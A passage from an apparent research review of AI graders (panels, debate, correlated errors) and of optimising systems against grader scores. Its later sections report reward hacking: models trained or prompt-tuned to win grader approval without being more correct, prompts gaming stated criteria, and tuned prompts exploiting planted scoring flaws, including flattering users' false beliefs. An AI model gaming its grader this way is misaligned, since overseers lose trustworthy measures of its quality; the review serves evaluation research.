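| Debate | Several model instances mark the answer, read one another's arguments and mark it again | Details that one grader overlooks |
| Division of labour | Agents extract claims, check them and summarise the findings before one of them gives a mark | Work too long for one reading, and facts that reading alone can't settle |

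*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why designers expect these arrangements to help. A model that reads an answer once may favour long answers or its own style, can't check claims against real-world evidence, and gives coarse marks when it must apply many criteria at once. Experiments support only some of these expectations.

### Repeated runs

Averaging repeated runs removes only random error, so its value depends on how much a grader's verdicts fluctuate. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured consistency without expert labels in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* Their graders compared pairs of answers to 650 questions, with six answers per question, and saw every pair in both orders. A pair counts as inconsistent if swapping the answers changes the verdict.

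Two Qwen3 models repeated the whole test ten times. The share of inconsistent pairs had a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points for one model and 0.26 for the other. But that share is an average over 9,750 pairs, so it could stay the same even if many individual verdicts changed.

Changing the order of the answers had a much larger effect. In a sample of 1,120 pairs, it changed Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's verdict 25% of the time and Llama 3 8B's 76% of the time. Running the grader once in each order exposes a preference for the first answer, which ten runs in the same order would preserve. Having the grader write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair cut inconsistency by 16%, so some of the problem came from criteria that shifted between pairs.

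Random variation matters more on small test sets. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) ran an unchanged system repeatedly on 120 claims, and its accuracy varied by about 3.3 points, or four claims, which is at least as large as many reported improvements.

### Do graders favour their own answers?

One hope is that mixed panels will cancel self-preference, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when grading. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model may prefer its own answer when that answer is in fact better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, addresses this problem by comparing the rank a grader gives its own answer with the rank outside graders give it. Every grader ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside graders did.

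Removing the rubric did not weaken self-preference. Hiding which model wrote each answer also does little to prevent it, since revealing the model's identity reduced the preference by about 8%. Some models, however, underrated their own answers. In the pairwise comparisons of *UDA* (2025), self-preference ranged from −38% to +90% on one dataset.

The evidence is mixed on whether graders favor their own answers when they have a reference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested graders that handle images as well as text and found self-preference in all of them, with and without references, though references changed the size of the bias in most cases. In the CFA essay study, however, GPT-4.1 had a reference and graded its own answers more harshly than the human grader did. This compares one model with one person, so it shows only that self-preference isn't inevitable.

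If one of five graders adds ten points to its own answers and the other four are neutral, averaging reduces the advantage to two points. Averaging doesn't work if the other graders share the preference. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026) had models and clinicians grade replies to 157 messages from prostate cancer patients. Each message had one reply written by clinical staff and another by a bot built on GPT-4. The graders had a rubric but no reference reply.

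| Grader | Bot's replies (out of 20) | Clinical staff's replies (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.70 | 15.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.05 | 13.14 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.50 | 13.57 |

Each of these graders favoured the bot by about 1.9 points, so a panel of all three would favour it by the same amount. The clinicians preferred the bot's replies only for empathy, and the staff's for completeness, correctness and clarity. The paper describes GPT-4 itself as favouring the bot, but a figure caption gives the staff the higher score, 19.45 to 17.7. The study is therefore better evidence of a shared preference for model-written text than of self-preference.

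### Why correlated errors weaken a vote

If nine graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be right 98% of the time. That drops to 80% if they all make the same errors.

The correlation between their errors determines how close a panel comes to either extreme. Let *K* graders each err with probability ε, and count an error as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. Each grader's result then has a variance of ε(1 − ε). If the errors of any two graders have a correlation of ρ, their covariance is ρε(1 − ε). The share of graders that err is the sum of the *K* results divided by *K*, so its variance contains *K* variances and *K*(*K* − 1) covariances, all divided by *K*²:

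variance = ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*

With *N* independent graders, the variance would be ε(1 − ε)/*N*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

*N* = *K* / [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ]

With nine graders and ρ = 0.5, this is 9/5 = 1.8. However many graders join the panel, the number can't exceed 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 3 graders | 5 graders | 9 graders | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
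| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

The formula describes how much the share of wrong votes varies, not how often the majority is wrong, so two panels with the same effective number of votes can differ in accuracy.

### Panels compared with their best member

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate among nine models from seven families. In the main task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They were given no reference answer, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation over 1,000 items was 0.39, which makes the nine graders equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

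Kohli also tested the panel on a second set of sentence pairs, on choosing the more plausible explanation of an event, and on choosing the better of two responses.

| Task | Panel | Best single grader | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
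| Better response (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main task, the panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If the graders had made errors independently, such cases would have been extremely rare. The five graders in the physics study also shared mistakes of this kind.

Mixing model families hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 between models from the same family. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different families. Keeping only the best model from each family left seven graders worth 1.93 votes. Giving more weight to accurate graders also barely helped. Asking all nine graders to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

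Some of this correlation may come from the labels. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and if the majority label is debatable, several sensible graders can be marked wrong on the same item. But debatable labels can't explain all of it, because the nine graders were still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 votes on RewardBench, where the correct choice was fixed in advance.

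A panel can still be useful to someone who doesn't know which grader is best. On the main task, the panel scored 4.5 points above the nine graders' average of 67.5%. Kohli notes that the best-known study favouring panels also compared them with their average member. Once expert labels have identified the best grader, there is little reason to pay for the other eight.

#### A test with references

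*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) is closer to ordinary reference-based grading. Its 16 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters each, received the question, a reference and a model-written solution, and marked the solution right or wrong. A program determined the correct verdict. Each configuration covered 64,824 judgments on mathematics, science and general reasoning.

The researchers formed all ten possible three-member panels from the five best graders. The panels were right between 88.82% and 89.61% of the time, and the best single grader, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The best panel's lead of 0.06 percentage points is about half the standard error, and picking the highest score from ten panels also biases that score upward.

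Laddha and colleagues attribute this to shared mistakes, which is plausible, but errors in the program's verdicts would produce the same pattern. If the program misreads a correctly formatted answer, every good grader will appear to be wrong on it. The researchers acknowledge that this may happen on a small fraction of problems.

Panels were somewhat more consistent than single models in tests by Feng, Wang and colleagues. A panel of three strong models was inconsistent on 6.7% of the easier pairs and 24.5% of the harder ones, compared with 7.2% and 25.0% for its best member. With three weaker models, the rate on the easier pairs fell from 13.3% to 11.6%. These gains in consistency don't show that the verdicts were more accurate.

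### What debate adds

In *SLMJURY*, debate made grading worse in every configuration. Three agents gave independent verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. The best debate used three copies of Qwen3-4B and scored 87.04%, while one copy alone scored 87.81%. The best debate between different models scored 3.29 points below its strongest member alone. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives the agents little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can spread among them.

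#### More debate, same evidence

Ji tested debate on a related task, deciding whether supplied evidence supports a claim. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat debated for two rounds as sceptic, advocate and subject expert, and fixed rules then combined their verdicts. Ji compared this panel with a single GPT-5 mini. The differences in the table are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Dataset | Single grader | Debate | Difference in points |
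|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 |
| Composed | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 |
| RAGTruth | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 (not significant) |
| HaluEval | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 (not significant) |
| WiCE | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 (not significant) |
| SciFact | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 |

The debate used a different model from the single grader, so these differences can't be attributed to debate, as Ji acknowledges. When a reasoning model replaced the single grader, debate's gain on VitaminC became a loss of 1.3 points. That comparison is also unclear, because the reasoning model's score of 90.9% is 5.6 points above the debate's score in the table, rather than 1.3, so something else must have changed as well.

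One comparison within the debate system avoids this problem and favours discussion. On WiCE, accuracy was 83.6% when the agents could read the earlier round and 78.8% when they couldn't. Ji gives no margin of error for this comparison.

Other results suggest that the agents mostly repeated themselves. Second-round arguments were usually very close in meaning to first-round ones. The advocate's and expert's errors had a correlation of 0.86, and the average across the three pairs of roles was about 0.67. By the formula above, three such agents are worth only 1.3 votes.

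Rewriting the roles did little to change this. Ji used an optimiser to produce seven alternative sets of role prompts and tested them on 120 new claims. The best set raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, but every other set also failed on the 49 claims it got wrong, so combining the sets would not have raised accuracy further.

#### Agreement without better decisions

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, studied seven graders from seven companies as they judged whether computer programs were correct. Each grader marked a program alone, then marked it again after seeing the others' verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. The true verdicts came from extensive tests of the programs.

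Of the 291 programs that Shu could follow through every round, the panel was unanimous on 39.5% before debate and 95.2% after one round. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two programs. After three rounds, all 22 of the panel's wrong verdicts were unanimous.

To find out what produced the agreement, Shu repeated the second marking with different information, using 280 programs that had usable replies in every condition.

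| What the graders saw before marking again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Blind first marks, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons, presented as the other graders' | 78.2% |
| Nothing from the others, only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| The others' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Most of the agreement appeared without any contact between the graders, and the reasons added only 4.3 points. The graders also followed false majorities. When they were shown random verdicts, about 90% of their changes were towards the displayed majority. A grader may therefore change its verdict in a debate without having found a better argument.

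Before the debate, a split vote was only a weak sign that the majority was wrong. The majority was wrong on about 9% of the programs with a split vote and 7% of those with a unanimous one. Shu emphasises that debate destroys a warning signal, because two thirds of the panel's errors before the debate came with a split vote, but 60% of all the programs had a split vote at that stage. Narrow votes were more informative. Among all 600 programs in the study, the majority was right on 65% of those with a 4–3 vote and 86% of the rest. Narrow votes could help decide which answers to send to an expert, but one round of debate removed nearly all of them.

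Shu dropped a program whenever any grader's reply was unreadable. This excluded more than half of the 600 programs, and the excluded ones had far more 4–3 votes, so the study can't show what debate does to the hardest cases. One model produced most of the unreadable replies. Agreement rose just as sharply without that model, but many contested programs were still missing.

#### When debate helps

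Feng, Wang and colleagues tested ChatEval, a debate system in which copies of one model play different roles. With Qwen3-4B, debate raised inconsistency from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easier pairs and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the harder ones. With the larger Qwen3-30B, debate raised inconsistency on the easier pairs but lowered it on the harder ones, from 64.9% to 51.8%.

That single improvement is doubtful. In the study's main results, the same model working alone was inconsistent on only 41.3% of the harder pairs, a lower rate than the debate's. The paper doesn't explain why the 64.9% baseline was unusually poor.

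In another form of debate, two models argue opposite sides and separate judges decide. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Results for individual model judges were mixed, and neither voting nor discussion significantly improved accuracy in groups of three to seven model judges.

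The human judges weren't experts, so they probably learned from the arguments. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were already right about 85% of the time before reading the debate, which left less for the arguments to add. In discussions between copies of one model, outnumbered judges changed their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in groups of different models, which is some evidence that variety helps in a discussion even if it does little for a vote.

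### Dividing the work

Dividing the work among agents can give a grader information that the answer doesn't contain. You et al. distinguish tools that collect evidence, for example by running code or retrieving a document, from tools that verify correctness, for example by checking a mathematical proof. Agents can also divide the work without tools, each reading part of the same text.

Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, combined both approaches to grade AI-assisted solutions to research problems in number theory. They analysed 137 written proofs, 120 of which came with supporting code. Their pipeline has four steps:

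1. Programs run the Python code and build any code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They record failures, output and unproved assumptions.
2. An agent summarises the written proof and lists its problems. A separate agent does the same for the code, so that neither summary influences the other.
3. An agent compares the two summaries and lists conflicts and shared problems.
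4. A grader marks the proof and the code as correct, partial or having major issues.

Three models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, each graded the submissions with and without the pipeline. The spending limit per verdict was the same in both conditions and included the cost of the summaries, so a larger budget doesn't explain the pipeline's better results.

| | Code, without / with the pipeline | Written proofs, without / with the pipeline |
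|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human verdicts | 54.2% / 63.3% | 66.2% / 63.3% |
| Kappa | 0.26 / 0.39 | 0.50 / 0.46 |
| Wrongly marked correct, as a share of all verdicts | 23.6% / 11.7% | 7.1% / 4.9% |
| Marked too generously | 37.5% / 25.8% | 20.0% / 18.7% |
| Marked too strictly | 8.3% / 10.8% | 13.9% / 18.0% |

With the pipeline, all three models agreed with the human verdicts more often on code and less often on written proofs. Without it, their overall agreement on code was 54.2%, the same as that of a grader that always answered "partial".

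One likely reason for the difference is that running code provides new evidence by showing whether the code works, which someone only reading it may misjudge. A summary of a proof adds no information and may leave out the step that matters.

Greater strictness could also explain much of the gain. The pipeline made the graders stricter on both tasks. This helped on code, where they had mostly been too generous, but not on proofs, where their errors were more evenly split between too generous and too strict. Telling the graders to mark more strictly might have produced part of the gain, but Sorani and colleagues didn't test that or measure the effect of each step separately.

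Except when marking Lean code, the human reviewers had seen test results and summaries from the same kind of pipeline, which may have raised the pipeline's agreement with them, though different models had written the summaries. Only one person reviewed each part of a submission, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed.

### When extra agents bring new evidence

Extra graders help most when they have information the first one lacks. In the example of the unconscious patient, five graders that treat the glucagon reference as complete will all withhold a point from the answer that gives intravenous glucose. Adding a sixth grader that does the same won't change the grade, and a debate among them may only make it look more certain. An agent that looks up the treatment guidelines could correct their shared mistake.

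New evidence can also be wrong, and if every grader relies on the same faulty note, their errors will be correlated again. The reference removes mistakes that graders share because they lack the same knowledge, but any error in it reaches the whole panel. None of these studies measured the correlation between the same graders' errors with and without a reference, so it's unclear which effect is larger.

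Developers can check whether a panel is worth its cost by having experts label a sample of answers. In Kohli's data, about 200 items were enough for a stable estimate of the effective number of votes. A fair test compares the panel with the best single grader, chosen on one set of labels and tested on another. If the single grader does as well, the money is better spent on running code, finding sources or buying more expert labels. Graders should get any such evidence before they see one another's verdicts. In Shu's study, replacing one grader's vote with the result of a partial software test corrected the panel's verdict on two programs when done before the debate, but on none when done afterwards.

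## Optimising the answering system against a grader

When developers tune the answering system instead of the grader, they optimise for the grader's marks. The score nearly always goes up, but it is harder to find out why.

### Four sources of a higher score

Suppose an optimiser raises a medical assistant's score from 60% to 70%. The answers may really be better, for example because the new prompt tells the assistant to check whether a patient is conscious before recommending anything by mouth. Or the new prompt may be no better than the old one and have scored well by luck on a small set of questions. It may contain an answer copied from a tuning question, which helps only if that question comes up again. Or it may lead the assistant to write in a way that the grader overrates, so more of the answers recommending fruit juice pass.

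Each check catches only some of these. The table shows whether a gain would remain under three of them.

| Source of the gain | New questions, same grader | Same questions, new grader | Same questions, blind experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| A lucky prompt | Disappears | Partly remains | Partly remains |
| Memorised answers | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
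| Exploited grader errors | Remains | Remains if the new grader makes the same errors | Mostly disappears |

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes new inputs from new evaluators because new questions can expose memorised answers but not a shortcut that works on every question. It cites a working system in which a rewritten prompt adopted vocabulary that scored well with the grader. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

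### How much luck adds

Suppose seven prompts are equally good, and their scores vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 24 tasks, each prompt's average has a standard error of 0.35/√24, or about 0.07. If the noise is independent, the highest of the seven averages will be about 1.35 standard errors above the true value, so that prompt will look about 0.10 better than it is.

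Developers normally test every candidate on the same tasks, which reduces the inflation. A hard task lowers all seven scores, so only the noise that differs between prompts affects which one wins. If the scores of any two prompts on the same task have a correlation of *r*, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 0.10 to 0.07. Using four times as many tasks halves it. The inflation grows slowly with the number of prompts, from 1.35 standard errors with seven to 1.70 with fourteen.

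### A research agent tuned with GEPA

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate lasting gains from luck and memorisation. Their agent answers questions by searching a fixed collection of news articles and writing a report with citations. A wrong answer scores zero, and a correct one scores a weighted average of four citation checks: whether the link exists in the collection, whether the source is relevant, whether it supports the claim, and whether the numbering is correct.

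GEPA rewrote the agent's two prompts using 24 training questions and selected one of seven candidates, including the original, using 24 validation questions. The researchers then tested the original and the selected candidate on 500 held-out questions. The training, validation and held-out sets had no topics in common. The researchers ran the whole procedure three times.

| Run | Gain on 24 validation questions | Gain on 500 held-out questions |
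|---|---|---|
| Main run | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| Second run | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| Third run | 0.147 | 0.112 |

In the main run, the held-out score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). Reporting only the validation score would have overstated this gain by a factor of about 2.6.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference of 0.12 to the winner's curse, in which the top-scoring prompt wins partly by luck. Their figures suggest that this could explain roughly half of it. Scores had a standard deviation of about 0.29, and the two prompts' scores on the same question had a correlation of about 0.4, so picking the best of seven equally good prompts would add about 0.06. The other half is about one standard error for a comparison on 24 questions, so chance could account for it.

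Noise that large also makes the choice of winner arbitrary, since the two best candidates scored 0.874 and 0.867 on validation. Two longer prompts scored 0.805 and 0.840. These gaps are also about the size of the noise, so they are weak evidence for the researchers' interpretation that extra length did harm.

#### An answer key that earned nothing

Nearly half of the winning prompt, by word count, was an answer key of training questions with their answers and source links. The key probably did not inflate the validation score, because the validation questions covered other topics. The researchers tested both prompts on the 24 training questions to see whether the key helped on questions it covered. The gain was 0.090, about the same as on new topics, and the share of correct answers stayed at 92%.

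The key may have been useless because the agent already answered 92% of these questions correctly, so knowing the answers could add little. Several entries in the key also didn't match the official answers. A copied answer would probably help much more on questions that a system usually gets wrong. With only 24 questions, the margin of error is about 0.13, too wide to exclude a moderate benefit.

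The useful part of the winning prompt was a short list of rules, such as giving the answer first, attaching one citation to each claim and checking that the cited page supports it. On 100 held-out questions, the full prompt scored 0.083 higher than the original prompt, and the version without its answer key scored 0.047 higher. Neither the 0.047 gain nor the further 0.036 with the answer key was statistically significant, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the rules.

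#### Feedback as a single number

In the main experiment, the model that rewrote the prompts saw comments on each check. The researchers also tried giving it only the overall score. They ran each version twice and tested the results on 120 held-out questions. Scores on these questions rose by an average of 0.075 with the comments but fell by 0.021 with only the overall score, even though the validation score had risen by 0.040.

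One of the two single-number runs found no improvement to accept, so the loss comes mostly from the other run and could be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that the optimiser found nothing that carried over to new questions when the feedback didn't show which check an answer had failed. Scoring every answer three times made the results steadier, but the held-out gain was 0.059, no larger than when each answer was scored once.

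#### Did the prompt exploit the grader?

Testing on new questions rules out luck and memorisation as explanations for the 0.079 gain, but a weakness in the grader could still explain it, because the same models marked all the answers. On 200 held-out questions, the share of links that existed in the collection rose from 83% to 91%, and this part of the gain doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Language models assigned the scores for relevance and for supporting the claim, which each rose by about 0.09.

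To check these models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, from a different company, grade answers to 12 questions. Its grades showed a gain of 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original graders, but 12 questions are too few to say much. One of the researchers also labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the grader's verdicts, and agreed with 80% of its decisions about whether the source supported the claim (kappa 0.60). In seven of the nine disagreements, the grader had accepted a source that was merely on the same topic. This check measures the grader's accuracy, but it doesn't test whether the grader is equally lenient towards both prompts, so it can't show that the gain is real.

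In a test of six questions, the optimised agent also used about 32% more tokens per question, mostly because it retrieved more text. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more research, which is a real benefit but uses more compute.

### Law exam answers and two graders

Elganayni and colleagues used a larger test set of Swiss law exam questions from the LEXam benchmark. They tuned prompts on 300 questions and measured gains of 2.79 to 6.74 points on another 2,541, so a lucky choice of prompt can't explain the gains. They also tuned each prompt twice, once with marks from the lenient Qwen3-32B and once with marks from the stricter DeepSeek-V3. Then they had each grader mark the answers from prompts tuned with the other.

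| Answering model | Tuned and marked by the lenient grader | Tuned with the lenient, marked by the strict | Tuned and marked by the strict grader | Tuned with the strict, marked by the lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.45 | +7.17 | +3.40 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.20 | +3.50 | +2.79 | +1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.51 | +3.92 | +4.72 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.74 | +12.06 | +5.97 | +5.77 |

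Every prompt also improved its score under the grader that was not used to tune it. For three of the four models, prompts tuned with the lenient grader scored higher under the strict grader than prompts tuned with the strict grader's feedback. These results are hard to explain if the optimiser had mainly learned one grader's quirks.

Elganayni and colleagues suggest that the strict grader's feedback led to narrow instructions, some of them naming particular articles of law, while the lenient grader's feedback led to general ways of organising an answer. The prompts they publish fit this account. However, the two graders differ in size and origin as well as leniency, so comparing one pair can't show that leniency caused the difference in instructions.

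Tuning against the combined graders, where an answer receives the lowest mark that any of them gives it, achieved much less. The score of the one model tested, Qwen3-32B, rose by 0.79 points, from 45.15 to 45.94, which is within the margin of error. The researchers' explanation is that the graders' conflicting criticisms gave the optimiser no clear direction. This seems more likely than the alternative, that most of the single-grader gains were specific to one grader and vanished when several had to agree. The prompt tuned with the lenient grader had gained 4.20 points with one grader and 3.50 with the other, so a prompt that scored higher with both graders was available.

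#### No expert regraded the answers

The researchers read the answers to the ten questions on which the grader's marks had risen most. They found the original answers weak and the new ones more detailed and legally plausible. In one case, the original prompt had limited the model's choice of applicable law, which prevented it from reaching the correct answer. This is evidence that some answers really improved. But the researchers looked only at the questions with the largest gains, and they don't describe a blind comparison. All the improved answers were also longer, and graders often favour longer answers.

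The study shows that both graders give higher grades to answers produced with the new prompts. Without blind regrading of a random sample, it can't show how much the legal quality improved, or whether it improved on average. Both graders might favour long, well-structured answers, which would also explain why the gain under one grader appeared under the other.

Such a check is feasible. The reported margins of error imply that marks have a standard deviation of about 25 points across questions. If the difference between the two prompts' marks varies about as much, experts would have to mark both prompts' answers to around 200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of five points.

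### Why a score can keep rising while answers get worse

Optimising an answering system against a grader causes problems when the grader overrates answers that are rare at first but become common through optimisation. A grader that is equally generous to every answer does no harm.

Wahi gives a numerical example with five possible answers. Three are common, and the grader marks them about right. The other two are rare and have true qualities of 0.40 and 0.10, but the grader gives them its highest marks, 0.92 and 1.00. The next table applies these figures to a system that writes several answers and returns the one with the highest mark.

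| Answers to choose from | Average mark from the grader | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Choosing from ten answers more than doubles the true quality, because the grader can tell the common answers apart. With a hundred, answers that the grader overrates turn up often enough to be chosen most of the time. The grader's marks rise throughout, so they can't be used to decide when to stop adding answers.

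### More convincing answers that are no more correct

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this effect in a small model, Qwen3-4B, which answered school maths questions and judged its own answers without a reference. Training then made it favour the kinds of answer it had accepted. Because this training changes the model's weights instead of its prompt, it optimises against the grader more strongly than prompt tuning usually does. A program separately compared every final number with the official solution, and neither the solutions nor the results of this comparison were used for grading or training.

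On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the grader accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. The grader accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards.

These figures also show that a correction can fail badly when it uses error rates measured before optimisation. The Rogan–Gladen formula correctly gives a corrected accuracy of 21% for the original model, but with the same error rates it gives 92% for the trained model.

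Training on the grader's verdicts caused the inflation. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the official solution, the gap between the grader's pass rate and true accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by three points.

#### Graders from other families accept the same errors

Zhou had other models grade the answers before and after training.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
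|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

A developer who used one of these models to confirm the improvement would have been misled, because the reported rates imply that the share of answers Llama passed rose by about 5 percentage points and the share Gemma passed by about 12, although accuracy hadn't improved. Training against the three-family panel didn't help either. The panel then accepted 73% of wrong answers, up from 41%, and Qwen3-14B, which had played no part in the training, accepted 85%, up from 56%. Kohli found that graders' shared mistakes limit the value of voting, and a system can also learn to exploit those mistakes when it is optimised against the graders.

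Making the grader write its own answer before judging removed nearly all of the problem. On 128 questions, a grader told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, which in effect served as a reference, it accepted about 1%. This works only if the grader can solve the question and a program or model can easily compare the two answers. On programming tasks, the same rule reduced the inflation for larger models but slightly increased it for the smallest, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

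#### How far the result applies

Zhou deliberately kept the answering model's accuracy low by making it answer in a fixed format without reasoning. With reasoning allowed, accuracy rose to between 76% and 88%, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points, compared with 74 in the main experiment, because a more accurate system gives the grader fewer wrong answers to accept. When Gemma 3 12B replaced Qwen as both answering model and grader, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

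The graders had no reference. A reference would have prevented most of these errors, because a grader given the official number will rarely accept a different one. References for free-text answers offer less protection. They establish what is correct on the points they list, but an optimiser can still affect everything they leave open, such as whether a vague sentence counts as covering a point or whether the grader flags a dangerous addition.

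### Prompts that game the criteria

An optimiser can also make answers worse while satisfying every criterion, if the criteria leave out something that matters. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, looked for this in 148 writing tasks with constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum length. They compared their optimiser, PrefPO, with an earlier one, TextGrad. Some of the rewritten prompts set stricter limits than the task did, which makes answers more likely to pass but restricts them unnecessarily.

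A language model flagged 86% of the prompts rewritten by TextGrad and 37% of those rewritten by PrefPO as gaming the criteria. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimiser had changed. If false alarms are equally common among rewritten prompts and the model misses no real cases, the true shares are about 84% and 28%. TextGrad gained little from the extra gaming. Its prompts passed the checks on all 20 attempts for 84.5% of the tasks, compared with 82.4% for PrefPO's.

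No person checked the flags. Singhal and colleagues point out that the model usually gave the same verdict on all three tries, but that shows reliability, not validity. TextGrad's prompts were almost 15 times as long as the originals, while PrefPO's were about five times as long. A longer prompt gives the model more text to flag. The difference between the optimisers is large enough that it's probably real, but the exact percentages are doubtful.

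#### When the prompt describes the exploit

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) planted flaws in the scoring of three tasks and used GEPA to tune the prompt of Qwen3-30B-A3B. One scoring rule rewarded wrong answers whenever a question contained a misleading hint. Another rewarded agreement with false beliefs, but only for users who trusted the model. In the third task, the model's comments on its own work could influence the grader. They also calculated a true score with the flaw removed.

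In general, the rewarded score rose and the true score fell. On the questions with hints, the best prompt for each kind of hint scored 0.86 to 0.90 under the flawed rule, but its true score was 0.38 to 0.40.

These results don't show how often exploitation happens in ordinary tuning. The researchers chose flaws that were easy to exploit, and in the runs that compared the two scores they told the optimiser to look for exploits. Without that instruction, the models that rewrote the prompts apparently tended not to suggest any.

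The prompts usually described the exploit in plain language. When another model removed those passages, the rewarded score fell, the true score rose and exploitation became less common. But this relied on knowing which exploit to look for, and a developer often won't know. Biddulph and Carroll found a few prompts that produced the exploit without describing it. Reading the prompts can also miss an exploit that the answering model already uses unprompted, since the prompt doesn't have to mention it.

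### Gains that survive a different check

Tuning against a grader can still produce real improvements, even when the grader has no reference answer. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B compare pairs of answers and used its preferences to choose and rewrite prompts. They tested the resulting prompts on 16 reasoning tasks with fixed answers, so the grader's errors couldn't raise the final score.

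The optimiser had the highest accuracy on 13 of the 16 tasks among methods that don't need known correct answers. It raised accuracy from 77% with no special prompt to 94% on a task about who is telling the truth, and from 50% to 64% on one about tracking seven objects. When two answers differed on these tasks, the grader chose the correct one 85% and 89% of the time, respectively. On a few other tasks, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly.

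A grader that usually prefers correct answers can guide a prompt search well. Zhou's maths model had less room to improve, since without reasoning its accuracy rose by only three points even when it was rewarded for correct answers. It could gain much more reward by becoming persuasive.

Wu and colleagues also tested their optimiser on open questions with written reference answers. Llama 3.3 had both guided the tuning and given the final marks, so they checked whether their optimiser's advantage over a rival depended on that model. They took ten prompts from each optimiser, kept the answers fixed, and had models from other families mark them from 1 to 5 against the references.

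| Grader | Prompt Duel Optimizer | Rival optimiser | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (original) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

The lead remained with every grader, although it was half as large when Claude 4.5 Sonnet graded. This is better evidence than agreement between Zhou's graders, because these graders could compare the answers with a reference. But it covers only one type of question, and both of the optimisers it compares relied on a model's preferences. If both had learned to write in a style that graders overrate, that part of their scores would cancel out.

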